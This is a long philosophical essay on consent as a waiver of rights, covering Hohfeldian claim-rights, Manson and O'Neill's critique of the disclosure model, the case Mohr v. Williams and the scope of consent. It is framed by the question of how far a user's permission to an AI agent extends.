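# Consent as a waiver of rights, and whether it can have limits when an AI system's actions cannot be listed

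## Rights, duties and what consent changes

A person who consents makes it permissible for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Examples are a patient agreeing to an operation, a householder letting the police in, and a friend lending out her car. On one account, consent is a waiver of rights. The person who consents releases someone else from a duty, and whatever that duty ruled out becomes permissible. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill proposed this account for medicine and medical research in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), against the common view that informed consent is a transfer of information.

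The idea also applies outside hospitals, to guilty pleas, powers of attorney and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying, sending or deleting things, with a user's access. A person who connects an agent to her email and her bank has given it permission to act, but nobody, including its developer, can list beforehand everything it might do. Whether her permission still has limits depends on what a waiver is and which rights and duties it leaves in place. A blood test is a good first example because hardly anything about it is in dispute.

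### Claim-rights and the power to change them

A nurse may not put a needle in a patient's arm to draw blood until she agrees. Until then, he owes her a duty not to do it, which means he would wrong her in particular if he went ahead.

Philosophers call the patient's side of this relation a claim-right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the standard definition, based on the scheme of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918): A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty can also be to refrain from something, such as piercing the patient's skin. Some claim-rights come from an agreement and bind one party, as an employee's right to her wages binds her employer. The patient's right not to be pierced binds everyone and doesn't depend on an agreement.

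When the patient rolls up her sleeve and holds out her arm, the nurse no longer has a duty not to draw her blood. In Hohfeld's terms, the patient has used a power, which is an ability to alter one's own or somebody else's rights and duties. A ship's captain uses a power to create a duty when she orders a midshipman to scrub the deck. Consent of this kind instead releases people from duties, as Dougherty (2021) puts it in *Consent*. The patient is the consent-giver, the nurse is the consent-receiver, and the patient's act is a waiver, which releases a particular party from a particular duty to her. The nurse may now draw the blood, but her consent does not oblige him to.

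Philosophers disagree about whether she has to do anything outward to give consent. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) sets out the two main positions. Some philosophers hold that the waiver happens in the mind, and that holding out an arm merely reports it. Others hold that there is no waiver until the person consenting communicates it, or at least tries to. Medical practice requires some outward sign, though a small one is enough.

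People need the power to waive a right because, as Manson points out in *The Scope of Consent*, a right against being touched keeps intruders away but also gets in the holder's way when she wants medical care. Renzo adds that without this power, she could get a blood test only if the nurse wronged her. The patient can consent for good reasons or bad ones, or on a whim. Manson contrasts her with an official who grants "building consent" and has to apply set criteria about sites and materials.

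The waiver removes one objection to the act, but other objections can remain. In Renzo's example, someone late for a flight asks to borrow a car, and the owner says yes. The borrower no longer wrongs the owner by taking it, but taking it might still be wrong all things considered if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family has to manage for days without a car.

### What the waiver leaves in place

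Manson argues that a patient who consents keeps her right and makes a limited exception to it, which allows some parties to do some things. If she lets a nurse put a needle in her, the porter standing by the bed still may not do so, and the nurse may not also take a sliver of skin.

A computer's owner has a claim that other people not use it, and she can give up that claim in at least three ways. She can waive it by letting a friend use the computer, annul it by abandoning the computer, or transfer it by selling the computer or giving it away. If she abandons the computer, it is no longer hers and nobody needs to ask before using it. Only a waiver leaves her the owner, and everyone except the friend still has a duty not to use the computer. Someone who treats permission for one thing as permission for everything mistakes a waiver for something closer to abandonment.

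The scope of consent is the set of actions, by particular parties, that the consent makes permissible. The scope seems obvious when someone consents to a needle in the arm, but what determines it is a hard question when someone consents to surgery.

### Whose rights a person can waive

The patient cannot permit the nurse to take blood from the man in the next bed. The nurse owes that man a duty not to pierce his skin, and the patient has no power over that duty. According to Renzo, a person's power covers only the consent-sensitive duties that others owe to her, meaning the duties to her that her consent can lift.

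That formula has two restrictions. The duty must be owed to the person who consents, and it must be of a kind that consent can lift, which some duties may not be. The usual example is slavery. Most people think that nobody can make it permissible for someone else to own her, however freely she agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* raises the possibility that a few medical rights also cannot be waived, such as the right not to be in a clinical trial that one cannot leave.

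A person can also be wrong about what she has the power to permit. Manson imagines two people who jointly own an item that either may sell. One sells it without the other's knowledge. The second owner then tells a third person he may use it. She speaks clearly and sincerely, but she gives no valid permission because she no longer has the power to do so.

Parents are a limited exception. A mother can permit the nurse to draw blood from her small son, although the right not to be pricked is his, but she cannot do so for anyone else's child. Her power also normally ends when her son becomes the only person who can permit his own treatment. Manson asks whether parents should lose this power all at once or keep a reduced form of it for a time, perhaps to permit life-saving treatment that an adolescent refuses.

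Similarly, a proxy may decide for adults who cannot decide for themselves. In the Belmont Report of 1979, a US national commission on research ethics said these proxies should be the people most likely to understand the person's situation and act in her best interest. A proxy therefore has less freedom than a patient who decides for herself. The patient can refuse a blood test on a whim, but a proxy who did so on her behalf would be failing her.

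### When consent is valid

Suppose a man threatens to kill the owner of a prize motorbike unless she signs a form saying that he may take it, and she signs. The form has a definite content, since it names only him and covers only the motorbike, but it permits nothing. Manson, who gives this example, compares the form to a forged theatre ticket, which can be for a particular musical and still be invalid.

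Consent is valid when it releases the consent-receiver from the duty. Lists of the conditions for valid consent vary little. NHS 111 Wales tells patients in *Consent to treatment* that consent must be voluntary and informed, and that the person must have the capacity to make the decision. Philosophers mostly start from the same conditions. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich hold that valid consent requires understanding as well as competence and voluntariness.

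Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question, so someone with dementia may be able to decide whether a neighbour can come into the house but not whether to have major surgery. For Manson, a patient must understand that she has the power to permit, what she is doing when she gives permission, and something about the act and who will perform it. Bromwich and Millum, in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, treat the power to alter claims as part of competence itself, which connects competence to rights.

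Coerced consent is not voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually define coercion as threatening to make someone much worse off, if she refuses, than she is now or ought to be. Desperate circumstances are harder to classify, but a lack of good options probably cannot void a waiver by itself. Some writers conclude that a poor man's consent to a risky trial is involuntary if joining is his only way to get a life-saving drug, since he has no decent alternative. But a rich woman whose only options are a very unpleasant drug and death has no decent alternative either, and it would be absurd to forbid her doctor to treat her.

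The third condition, information, is the most difficult. Nobody can know everything about what she agrees to, and courts have used several standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. Philosophers also disagree about whether telling is enough. If a doctor explains a risk clearly and the patient does not take it in, some think her consent is still valid because she had a fair opportunity to understand, while others think the doctor still has more to do. Both disputes raise the question of why information should affect the validity of consent at all.

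### The disclosure model

One answer is the disclosure model, on which consent legitimates an action because someone gave the consent-giver the relevant information and she chose in light of it. "Disclosure" means what the consent-receiver tells her before she decides. On this view, the nurse may use his needle because the patient had heard what it was for and what it might do to her, and agreed knowing this.

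For most of its history medicine had no such idea. Hippocratic advice to physicians in ancient Greece was to conceal most things from the patient. The modern rules go back to the trials of the physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and to the set of standards that came out of those trials, *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947. Its first point makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity and must be able to choose without force, fraud, deceit or duress. He must also know and comprehend enough to reach "an understanding and enlightened decision", and for that purpose the experimenter has to tell him certain things before he accepts:

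- the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment
- the method and means of conducting it
- the inconveniences and hazards that one can reasonably expect
- the effects on his health or person that may possibly come of it

The Code puts freedom from force ahead of knowledge, and lack of information was hardly what made the camp experiments crimes. But later rule-makers kept extending the list of what subjects must be told. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Under information, it notes that most codes specify items for disclosure, which by then included alternative treatments and the freedom to withdraw. It says that doctors' customary standard for disclosure would probably not be enough for research, where no common understanding exists yet, and suggests asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. The US rules on research with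 human subjects, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), contain nine basic elements of disclosure and nine more to add where appropriate. They also require the consent form to open with a short statement of the key points and forbid it to be a mere list "of isolated facts".

A rule that researchers must tell people things can be justified as a way to protect patients' health, deter abuse or keep the public's trust in doctors, but none of these reasons explains why consent counts. The disclosure model goes further and treats the telling as part of what makes the act legitimate. Blood tests fit this model badly, because the law does not generally require forms or disclosures for a standard blood draw, and holding out an arm seems to be enough. A defender of the model can reply that most adults already know what a blood test involves, so there is nothing to disclose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's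 entry on informed consent describes a case where that reply does not apply, in which a busy nurse realises that his patient knows almost nothing about blood tests. Intuitively, he still does not owe her a long talk about the remote and minor risks of a clean needle, though he would owe her an honest answer if she asked, and he could not go ahead if she pulled her arm away.

### Other things people call a waiver

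In medical ethics, "waiver of informed consent" usually refers to something other than consent itself. Sometimes it refers to a patient who asks the surgeon not to tell her the possible complications. This is a waiver in the ordinary sense, but of her right to hear about the risks. The surgeon's duty not to cut her is separate, so he still needs her consent to the operation.

At other times the phrase refers to a decision by an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects. Under the same US regulations, a board may waive the requirement to obtain informed consent if, among other conditions, the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. The FDA, the US drug regulator, adopted a similar provision for certain minimal-risk clinical investigations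 in December 2023. The board excuses the researchers from a rule, which may be justified, but neither the subjects, who may not know the study exists, nor the board on their behalf has released the researchers from a duty to the subjects. If someone has already refused broad consent, meaning consent to the storage and later research use of her identifiable samples or data, the board cannot override her refusal.

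The regulations ban any consent form that makes a subject "waive or appear to waive" her legal rights, or that releases the researchers from liability for negligence. Consent can still be a waiver, because the ban concerns different duties. A subject who lets a researcher draw her blood waives a right, which lifts his duty not to pierce her skin. He still has a duty to draw the blood carefully, and she keeps the right to sue if he does not.

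## Manson and O'Neill's proposal of 2007

Informed consent was already one of the most written-about subjects in medical ethics when Manson and O'Neill published their book. According to a review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), more than 1,800 articles on it appeared in 2002–3 alone. Official standards had become so demanding that doctors and researchers seemed to have to either go on ignoring them, which Manson and O'Neill call "systematic hypocrisy", or try in earnest to meet them and get very little medical work done.

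In their closing chapter, *Some conclusions and proposals*, Manson and O'Neill accept that some doctors fall short of standards they could have met. But they blame many of the failures on the standards themselves, which make excessive or even impossible assumptions about informing and consenting. They therefore go back to what it is to inform somebody and why anyone needs that person's consent, rather than lowering the standards or keeping them and accepting that practice will fall short.

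### The conduit and the container

People often talk about information as if it were a substance that a leaflet contains, a doctor gets across and a patient takes in. Manson and O'Neill call this the conduit/container model, because it treats people as containers and communication as a pipe between them. In the chapter *Informing and communicating*, they describe information under this model as "quasi-spatial semantic stuff".

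They object that the picture hides the act of communicating. Suppose a surgeon hands a patient an accurate leaflet in a language she can't read. She now holds the information he gave her, but he hasn't informed her of anything. Informing is something one person does with another, and Manson and O'Neill argue in *Information and communication* that its success depends on a framework of norms. The surgeon has to consider what this patient already knows and what she needs to hear. She is active too, since she may doubt him, misunderstand him, or draw conclusions he never mentioned.

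The metaphor makes more information look like better information. A regulator who worries that patients know too little will lengthen the list of things doctors must tell them. But a patient given three extra pages on rare side effects may give up reading and learn less about the common ones. Someone who thinks only about how much information the doctor sent will miss this.

A defender of the disclosure model could fairly object that nobody holds so naive a view. The Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report both required comprehension as well as disclosure. Manson and O'Neill's criticism still has some force against these documents, because comprehension in them is a check on whether the information arrived, and the list of what to send stays much the same for everybody. But the criticism does not refute the disclosure model by itself. Someone could give up the metaphor, agree that informing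 is a skilled act between two people, and still hold that consent legitimates an operation because the patient made an informed choice. To answer that, Manson and O'Neill also have to address autonomy, the usual explanation of why informed choices count.

### O'Neill against autonomy

O'Neill had made the case against autonomy a few years before the book, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003). She points out that writers on medical ethics constantly say that informed consent respects the patient's autonomy, but mean very different things by "autonomy". She quotes a survey in which the philosopher Gerald Dworkin found people equating it with liberty, dignity, integrity, self-knowledge and freedom from obligation, among other things.

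O'Neill's main argument would work even if everyone agreed on a definition of autonomy. Consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as bold and reflective ones. A patient who agrees to an operation because her family has always done what doctors say has consented as fully as one who spent a month reading medical journals. If autonomy means more than choosing, such as thinking critically or being independent, consent procedures don't secure it, so it can't be the reason they matter.

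A believer in autonomy can reply that the patient deserves respect as the person who gets to decide, however well or badly she does it. James Wilson takes roughly this position in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* (2007). He agrees that O'Neill has found a serious problem, but he proposes to rethink autonomy as a liberal commitment to letting people make certain kinds of decision for themselves. This seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes a lot. If respect for the patient's choice doesn't depend on how well she thinks, then autonomy gives no obvious reason to keep lengthening the consent form.

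O'Neill's own proposal in 2003 was more modest. She argued that consent procedures matter because they give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. In practice, this meant that patients should be able to get more information whenever they want it, which lets them check that nobody is deceiving them. They should also be able to withdraw their consent wherever that is possible, which lets them check that nobody is coercing them. For example, a patient can withdraw consent partway through chemotherapy, but not after a surgeon has removed her appendix.

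Patients may want more than this from the consent process. *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* (2014) compared several views of what consent is for, and patients preferred one based on John Stuart Mill's idea of individual autonomy to one based on avoiding deception and coercion. But an operation can be permissible even if the consent process doesn't give patients everything they want from it.

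The 2003 proposal has a more serious gap. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping patient without having asked her has told her no lies and made no threats, yet he has plainly wronged her. O'Neill could stretch the word "coercion" to cover him, but it is simpler to say that he had a duty not to cut her and nothing had released him from it. O'Neill also rests the ban on coercion on what she calls principled autonomy, a Kantian idea of acting on principles that everyone could adopt, but Wilson argues that the wrongness of coercion does not follow from it. The 2007 book avoids much of this trouble because it starts from the duties themselves.

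### Justification, scope and standards

In the chapter *How to rethink informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill argue that each picture of communication supports its own account of why consent is needed, how far it reaches, and how well the parties must carry it out.

Manson and O'Neill justify consent by appeal to ordinary obligations, such as the duties not to cut, drug or confine people, which a patient waives by consenting. This makes consent secondary, since a duty has to exist before anyone can waive it. O'Neill was still defending the idea in 2015, at a London School of Economics event with the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. The event's announcement, *On Informed Consent* (O'Neill and Wolff, 2015), opens with the claim that informed consent is not the most fundamental ethical standard.

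Manson and O'Neill locate consent in "communicative transactions between agents" (quoted in *Advance research directives*, 2021) and treat it as a declarative speech act. Such an act is an utterance or gesture that changes how things stand, as when an umpire declares a player out. The change can affect people outside the conversation. A bystander ought to stop a stranger who is about to cut a patient open, but once the patient has consented to a surgeon's cutting her, the bystander has neither a duty nor a right to stop the surgeon.

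Consent therefore covers only what the surgeon proposed, because the patient waives only the duties that would otherwise prevent it. She agrees to the operation as he described it, so his wording matters, but he could never describe it completely. O'Neill observes that a description can always be expanded, so a search for perfectly specific consent has no end. In the book, Manson and O'Neill add that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

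The surgeon has to communicate well enough for the patient to waive the rights he is asking her to waive. He has to speak so that she can follow him, tell her things that bear on her decision, and be honest. Whether he meets each of these standards depends partly on who she is. An explanation that suits a retired nurse may be useless to a frightened teenager.

Some evidence suggests that people differ about what is relevant. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan describes a survey about consent to a study that stores biological samples. In the survey, 95 per cent of the ethics committee members rated information about the right to withdraw as extremely important, but only 58 per cent of the subjects rated it similarly highly. This makes it harder to believe that the same list of facts is relevant to everybody. It doesn't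 show that the committees were wrong, since a subject may not care about the right to withdraw until she wants to use it.

### Why stricter and more uniform rules do not follow

The review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* illustrates the point about uniformity by comparing a pulse check with open-heart surgery. A nurse who takes a pulse holds the patient's wrist for half a minute. He needs her to waive his duty not to touch her there, which she can do by holding out her hand. A heart surgeon needs to put the patient under for hours, open her chest and usually stop her heart. This involves many things he may not otherwise do to her, and she can't be expected to work them out for herself, so he needs to explain a lot, while the nurse may not need to explain anything.

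On the waiver model, the different requirements for the pulse check and the surgery follow from the same principle, so the difference needs no separate justification. A uniform rule would either require pointless explanations for the pulse check or demand too little of the surgeon. Manson and O'Neill therefore want a flexible policy based on "the obligations and expectations to be waived, and the reasons for waiving them".

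In the discussion after her 2003 paper, O'Neill had similarly contrasted giving a blood sample with having surgery, joining a trial or letting researchers use one's data. She opposed a mandatory form for all of them, and thought it wrong to make people deal with something as complicated as a mortgage application at a difficult time in their lives. She also warned that long forms with many separate items may reassure administrators, because they protect against lawsuits, but lead patients and doctors to treat consent as ticking boxes.

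She explained the contrast a little differently, mainly by the level of risk, which doesn't always vary with the duties a patient waives. Whether a doctor injects a vitamin or an untested drug, the patient waives the duty not to pierce her skin, but most people would expect the doctor to tell her much more about the drug. Defenders of the waiver model have to explain this difference, perhaps by adding a duty not to expose her to serious risk, which she must waive separately. The pulse check and the heart operation are easy cases partly because the risks and the duties waived increase together.

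### How far Manson and O'Neill go

In a passage that Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent* reprints, Manson and O'Neill hope that the "juggernaut" of consent requirements will be "reformed and reduced", but they don't propose to abolish the requirements. Their book isn't an attack on informing patients, and they don't claim that a doctor's explanation matters only because it identifies which duties the patient is waiving.

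Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), reads Manson and O'Neill as holding that valid consent depends on successful communication between the two parties. The doctor must therefore disclose the nature, purpose, risks and benefits of what he proposes, along with the alternatives, and the patient must understand all of it. This is a moderate version of the waiver model, in which consent waives duties only if the communication succeeds.

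The strict version of the waiver model goes further, holding that disclosure affects validity only by settling what the patient waives. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that he will take out her gallbladder, and mentions a small risk of injury to her bile duct. She understands the operation but doesn't take in the risk, and she signs. On the moderate version, as Dougherty describes it, her consent is defective because part of the communication failed. On the strict version it may well be valid, since she knew who would cut her and what he would remove. Her mistake about the risk would matter only if it changed which duties she had waived.

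Several other philosophers are closer to the strict version. Sreenivasan holds that people who join medical research need to understand only what consenting means and a basic description of what will happen to them, such as injections. Tom Walker holds that a doctor must make sure the patient understands a procedure only under descriptions that would make it wrong to perform without her specific consent. These would include "putting a needle in your arm" but not the brand of the needle. Millum and Bromwich hold that the patient must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, meaning how her rights against the other person will change.

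None of them adopts the strict version outright. Dougherty points out that they still expect doctors and researchers to take reasonable steps to disclose risks, benefits and alternatives, and treat this as a condition of valid consent. But they relax the demand that the patient understand it all. Bromwich and Millum (2013) say more generally that consent can be valid even if the person giving it has not understood everything the other person ought to have told her.

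### Two objections from Emma Bullock

In 2010 the philosopher Emma Bullock argued that Manson and O'Neill's theory is open to their own criticisms of the disclosure model. They had complained that the old rules asked for more than doctors could deliver, and she replied that their account of communication is also too intricate for doctors to satisfy. She also argued that they tacitly rely on autonomy, which they had dismissed as a justification.

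The first objection is partly right, because the theory is complicated. But a theory of communication can be complicated without communication being hard. People lend each other cars every day, and understand each other, without being able to state a single norm of communication. Manson and O'Neill can reply that their norms describe what a sensible nurse already does, and that in many cases, such as the pulse check, there is very little to communicate.

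That reply works less well for a complicated operation or a clinical trial. Dougherty cites many studies in which patients and research subjects failed to understand basic facts they had been told. If valid consent requires them to understand the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, then much consent is invalid, and attributing this to failed communication instead of failed transfer hardly helps. A doctor who adapts his explanation to the patient will probably do better than one who recites a list, but he will still fail fairly often. So the objection succeeds against the moderate version in just the cases where consent is most important. The strict version is less vulnerable because it requires the patient to understand less.

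Bullock's other objection is that Manson and O'Neill need to explain why only the patient has the power to waive the surgeon's duty, and not her doctor, who may be a better judge of what is good for her. The obvious answer is that it is her body and therefore her decision, which sounds like respect for autonomy. Manson and O'Neill could answer that she can lift the duty because the surgeon owes it to her. But that doesn't explain why the duty isn't one that nobody could lift, or one that a committee could lift on her behalf.

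Manson and O'Neill could appeal instead to the patient's interest in being able to get medical care. But that interest alone doesn't explain why she may refuse a treatment that would clearly do her good. Explaining that seems to require some idea that people are in charge of their own bodies.

The best reply is probably to admit this and deny that it does much damage. Autonomy can explain why a patient has the power to waive even if she does not have to choose autonomously each time she uses that power. The timid patient who always does what doctors say has the same power as anyone else. Manson and O'Neill would then lose their claim to have done without autonomy, but they would keep their argument against ever longer disclosures, which depended on rejecting autonomy as a standard for individual choices. Later writers have combined the two ideas without apparent difficulty. *Transformative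 experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023), for example, bases consent on respect for autonomy and then, citing Manson and O'Neill, describes it as waiving ethical requirements in limited ways.

### Ellen signs without reading

Two other accounts of consent compete with the waiver model, and an example from the bioethicist Lynn Jansen helps show where they differ. Ellen signs a consent form without reading it. Suppose the form is for a drug trial, it describes the trial clearly and honestly, and the researcher has given her plenty of time.

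In 1986, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp held that valid consent is an autonomous authorization. According to the summary in *“The angel of the house” in the realm of ART*, an article about egg and embryo donation, they count an action as autonomous only if the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. Ellen signs intentionally and without pressure, but she doesn't understand what the trial involves, so she has not authorized it. As Dougherty notes, on this account the understanding doesn't have to come from the researcher. Ellen would have authorized the trial if she had learned what it involves from another source.

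Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer look mainly at how the researcher behaves. On their fair transaction account, the researcher may go ahead if he has treated Ellen fairly and responded reasonably to her signature. They don't require her to understand the trial. In *From the director: informed consent, fair transaction, and fond remembrance*, the director of PRIMR, an American association for research ethics, praises their paper on this account but isn't sure about agreeing with it.

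On the waiver model, whether Ellen waived her right depends largely on what she thought she was doing. If she knew she was joining a trial in which a researcher would inject her with a new drug, then on the strict version she may well have permitted the injections. If she thought the form was a parking receipt, she waived nothing, because she didn't know she was giving anyone permission. On the fair transaction account, the researcher may still be allowed to inject her in the parking case if he had no way of knowing about her mistake. A defender of the waiver model would more naturally say that he still had a duty not to inject her but broke it blamelessly.

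Manson and O'Neill's proposal has less clear implications for Ellen when she knows that it is a drug trial but doesn't know the risks. If Dougherty reads them correctly, her consent is invalid because the researcher's message never reached her. But in 2003 O'Neill wrote that a patient who decides on limited information has judged it to be enough, and that nobody has deceived her so long as she can get more accurate information when she asks. By that standard, Ellen's consent seems valid. Either O'Neill had adopted a stricter standard by 2007, or Dougherty's reading is too strict for patients who choose not to hear everything.

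Sreenivasan offers an argument for accepting Ellen's consent. In many jurisdictions, he says, people may decline to hear some or all of the standard disclosure and still join a trial. He imagines a dying patient who has decided to enrol in a trial that is her last chance of treatment, and who fears that hearing the risks in detail would scare her off. If she may skip those details and still validly consent, then understanding them can't be a condition of valid consent. Anyone who insisted on the condition would have to deny her that option, which would be odd for someone who believes in autonomy.

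Dougherty reaches a similar result by appealing to responsibility. If the researcher has done his duty to disclose and Ellen chooses not to read, she can't later complain that he didn't inform her. But Dougherty claims this only for some facts. Ellen can take responsibility for not knowing how often the drug causes headaches. If she skipped the page describing the trial's injections and thought she was agreeing to fill in a questionnaire, she hasn't consented to the injections, even though she was careless and signed.

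## Surgery and blood tests: what sets the limits of a waiver

Anna Mohr went to Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about trouble with her right ear. He found a large perforation in the eardrum and a polyp behind it, and advised her to let him remove the polyp and some diseased bones. After taking advice from another doctor, she agreed. Williams had tried to look at her left ear too, but something was blocking it, and she went into hospital believing that it was healthy. When she was unconscious, he examined the left ear properly and found it in a worse state than the right, with dead bone in the wall of the middle ear. He decided that the right ear did not need the operation, and operated on the left instead.

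Mohr sued for assault and battery, claiming that the surgeon had badly damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial, and both sides appealed. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Brown wrote for the Minnesota Supreme Court that a patient who agrees to an operation authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further".

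Williams argued that Mohr had consented through a Dr Davis, whom the court took to be her family doctor, because Davis had been in the room, had confirmed the diagnosis and had not objected. He also argued that the disease was dangerous enough for him to need no consent, and that a skilful operation done with good intentions could not be battery. Brown replied that Davis had come to calm Mohr's nerves and had no evident authority to change the plan. A surgeon may go further than agreed if he discovers something during an operation that threatens the patient's life or health. But Williams had found the disease through a separate examination, and whether it was urgent was a question for the jury. His good faith could reduce the damages, but it could not make an unauthorised operation lawful.

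At the second trial, Mohr won $3,500. The judge set the verdict aside because he thought Williams had faced an emergency, but Lewis (1906), in *Mohr v. Williams*, reversed that decision. Williams had known about the blockage in the left ear for nearly three weeks without investigating it, which made it hard to believe that the ear could not wait until Mohr woke up.

The ruling seems right, but it is harder to explain why. Mohr had agreed to let Williams operate on her ear to treat disease, and that description fits what he did. Even if he had operated on her right ear, he would have done many things she had never thought about, such as using one make of scalpel rather than another, without going beyond her consent. So it isn't enough to say that she never had the left ear in mind. We also need to explain why the choice of ear matters to her consent when the choice of scalpel doesn't.

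### Consent under a description

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, classes consent as a propositional attitude, a state of mind directed, like a belief or a wish, at some description of things. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. In the same way, O'Neill argues, someone who consents to an action under one description has not automatically consented to it under another, even a closely related one. Consent to a proposal doesn't carry over to its logical implications, its effects, or its finer details.

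A patient may consent to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean. O'Neill holds that such a patient has not consented to receiving the bad news. O'Neill concludes that people give proper consent to rather little, so consent can justify little of what doctors do. Mohr knew so few details of an operation on her right ear that, if O'Neill is correct, it would have been almost as hard to justify as the one on her left.

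One could try to fill the gap with implied consent, as Williams did when he relied on Davis's silence. O'Neill objects that, on this view, people may turn out to consent to everything they don't actively refuse. A patient may stay silent because she hasn't noticed what is happening or is afraid of what will happen if she objects.

*Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (Hurd, 2005), a review of a book by the legal scholar Peter Westen, describes a narrower legal version of the same idea, which Westen calls constructive consent. The law treats consent to one thing as consent to whatever normally goes with it. An amateur hockey player who steps onto the rink constructively consents to an illegal cross-check, even if he never thought of it, because everybody knows that such fouls are common. This gives sensible results, but Westen admits that the consent is a fiction. Constructive consent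 also needs a limit, because without one Williams could have claimed that surgery on the left ear normally goes with surgery on the right.

### Open but bounded

Manson, who wrote the 2007 book with O'Neill, makes a similar point about descriptions in *The Scope of Consent* but draws a much less pessimistic conclusion. He distinguishes agreeing to something from permitting it. A patient who doesn't know that the nurse's syringe comes from Scotland has not agreed to have her blood taken with a Scottish syringe, but she may still have permitted the nurse to do exactly what he does with it.

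This is possible because people consent to action types, such as borrowing a camera, and not to particular actions, which are single performances at one time and place. Manson imagines a man who borrows a friend's camera while wearing a tie with eagles on it. If he had worn a tie with beagles on it, he would have performed a different particular action, but the friend's permission would cover either one. She may also not know what he will photograph, and he doesn't have to ask her again before each picture.

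Manson calls consent "open-but-bounded" and compares it to asking a shopkeeper for five red apples. The shopkeeper can choose any five from the box, so there may be a huge number of ways to fill the order, but none of them involves green apples, four apples, or five million. A set of permitted actions can be any size and still exclude most actions. Manson concludes that all consent is broad to some extent, and that the idea of "fully informed" consent is nonsense. The first conclusion bears on whether people can consent to future research on stored samples.

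This answers O'Neill's worry about finer details, because a patient can permit an action without knowing everything about it. But it doesn't yet explain what sets the limits of that permission. The customer set them herself by saying "red" and "five", but a patient who holds out her arm hasn't said anything, and most patients who do speak say very little.

### Which features count

A patient's consent to a blood test has to cover more than she specifically intends to allow, so her intentions alone can't set its limits. She intends to let the nurse take blood and doesn't intend to let him take skin. But she also doesn't intend to let him use a Scottish syringe, since she has no idea where the syringe comes from. If consent covered only actions whose every feature the patient had in mind, no nurse could ever take blood permissibly.

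Manson agrees that the syringe's origin is irrelevant, but he rejects the test of whether she would still have held out her arm if she had known about it. He imagines a woman who has casual sex with a man who wrongly takes it as the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known this would happen, but she did consent to the sex, though not to the pestering. Mohr's case suggests that the test also fails when a patient would have agreed but wasn't asked. If Williams had woken Mohr and explained what he had found, she might well have told him to operate on the left ear, but he didn't ask her, so she hadn't consented to it.

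Manson's own solution, which he takes from Hurd, starts with the duties that exist before anybody consents. There is a general duty not to pierce other people's skin, but no general duty not to touch them with Scottish things. A blood test with a Scottish syringe is an action of both types, and of endless others, but without consent it is wrong only because it pierces someone's skin. So the patient has to know that the nurse proposes to pierce her skin, and intend to let him. She need not know about any feature that would not have made the act wrong without her consent.

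*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) models consent on the criminal law's idea of a guilty mind. A man who deliberately sticks a needle in a stranger can't defend himself by saying he didn't know the needle was Scottish, because the needle's origin is not part of the offence. On Hurd's account, the same standard applies to consent. If a crime requires the offender to know that he is doing a certain thing, the other person's consent must be to that same thing.

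This also partly answers O'Neill's point about consequences. Hurd cites a Wisconsin case from 1891 in which an 11-year-old lightly tapped the shin of a 14-year-old, who eventually lost the leg. The court held the younger child liable for battery because he meant to make contact, although he meant no harm. If consent has to match what makes the act a battery, someone who agreed to such a tap would need to have considered the contact but not the injury. The tap would be permissible even though nobody had consented to the loss of a leg. Whether a serious risk of injury needs separate consent is a further question that is important in medicine.

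In a 2014 talk, *I wouldn't have consented if I'd known that could happen*, Walker similarly observes that people need consent only for things that would be wrong without it. Williams didn't need Mohr's consent to use a particular scalpel, because he owed her no duty about which one he used. He did owe her a duty not to cut either of her ears, and she released him from it only for the right ear.

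The duties alone do not fully determine the limits of a waiver. Williams could have described his duty as a single duty not to cut Mohr's ears, and claimed that she had waived it. Manson therefore argues that background norms determine which types of action need consent, and the patient's intentions determine which of these she permits and to whom. Mohr intended to waive the duty only for her right ear. But most people's intentions are vaguer, and others have to work them out from a few words or a gesture.

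### Big Needle and what words imply

Manson imagines a man who asks a woman for a kiss and hears "Oh yes, darling, do!" He may kiss her immediately. If he leaves the country and comes back for the kiss twenty years later, he can hardly claim that she has already agreed. She set no time limit, but she didn't need to, because they both knew what people normally mean by such an exchange. Someone who has something unusual in mind, such as five tiny apples, should say so.

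Millum and Bromwich use a case they call Big Needle to examine how this works. Dr Al-Bishi wants to take a small piece of muscle from Vincent's arm. She offers to show him the equipment, which her consent form also describes accurately, but Vincent is squeamish and doesn't look. She asks, "May I insert a needle into your arm?" He agrees, imagining the kind nurses use for blood tests. She uses a gun needle, which is so much wider that he would have refused if he had known.

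Vincent may have understood her even though he pictured the wrong needle, because people can understand each other while picturing different things. If a woman texts a friend that she is waiting outside in her car, he understands her even if he imagines a red Corvette and she drives a white Mini. But knowing what the word "needle" means doesn't show that Vincent understood her, because a gramophone needle is also a needle, and he hasn't agreed to one.

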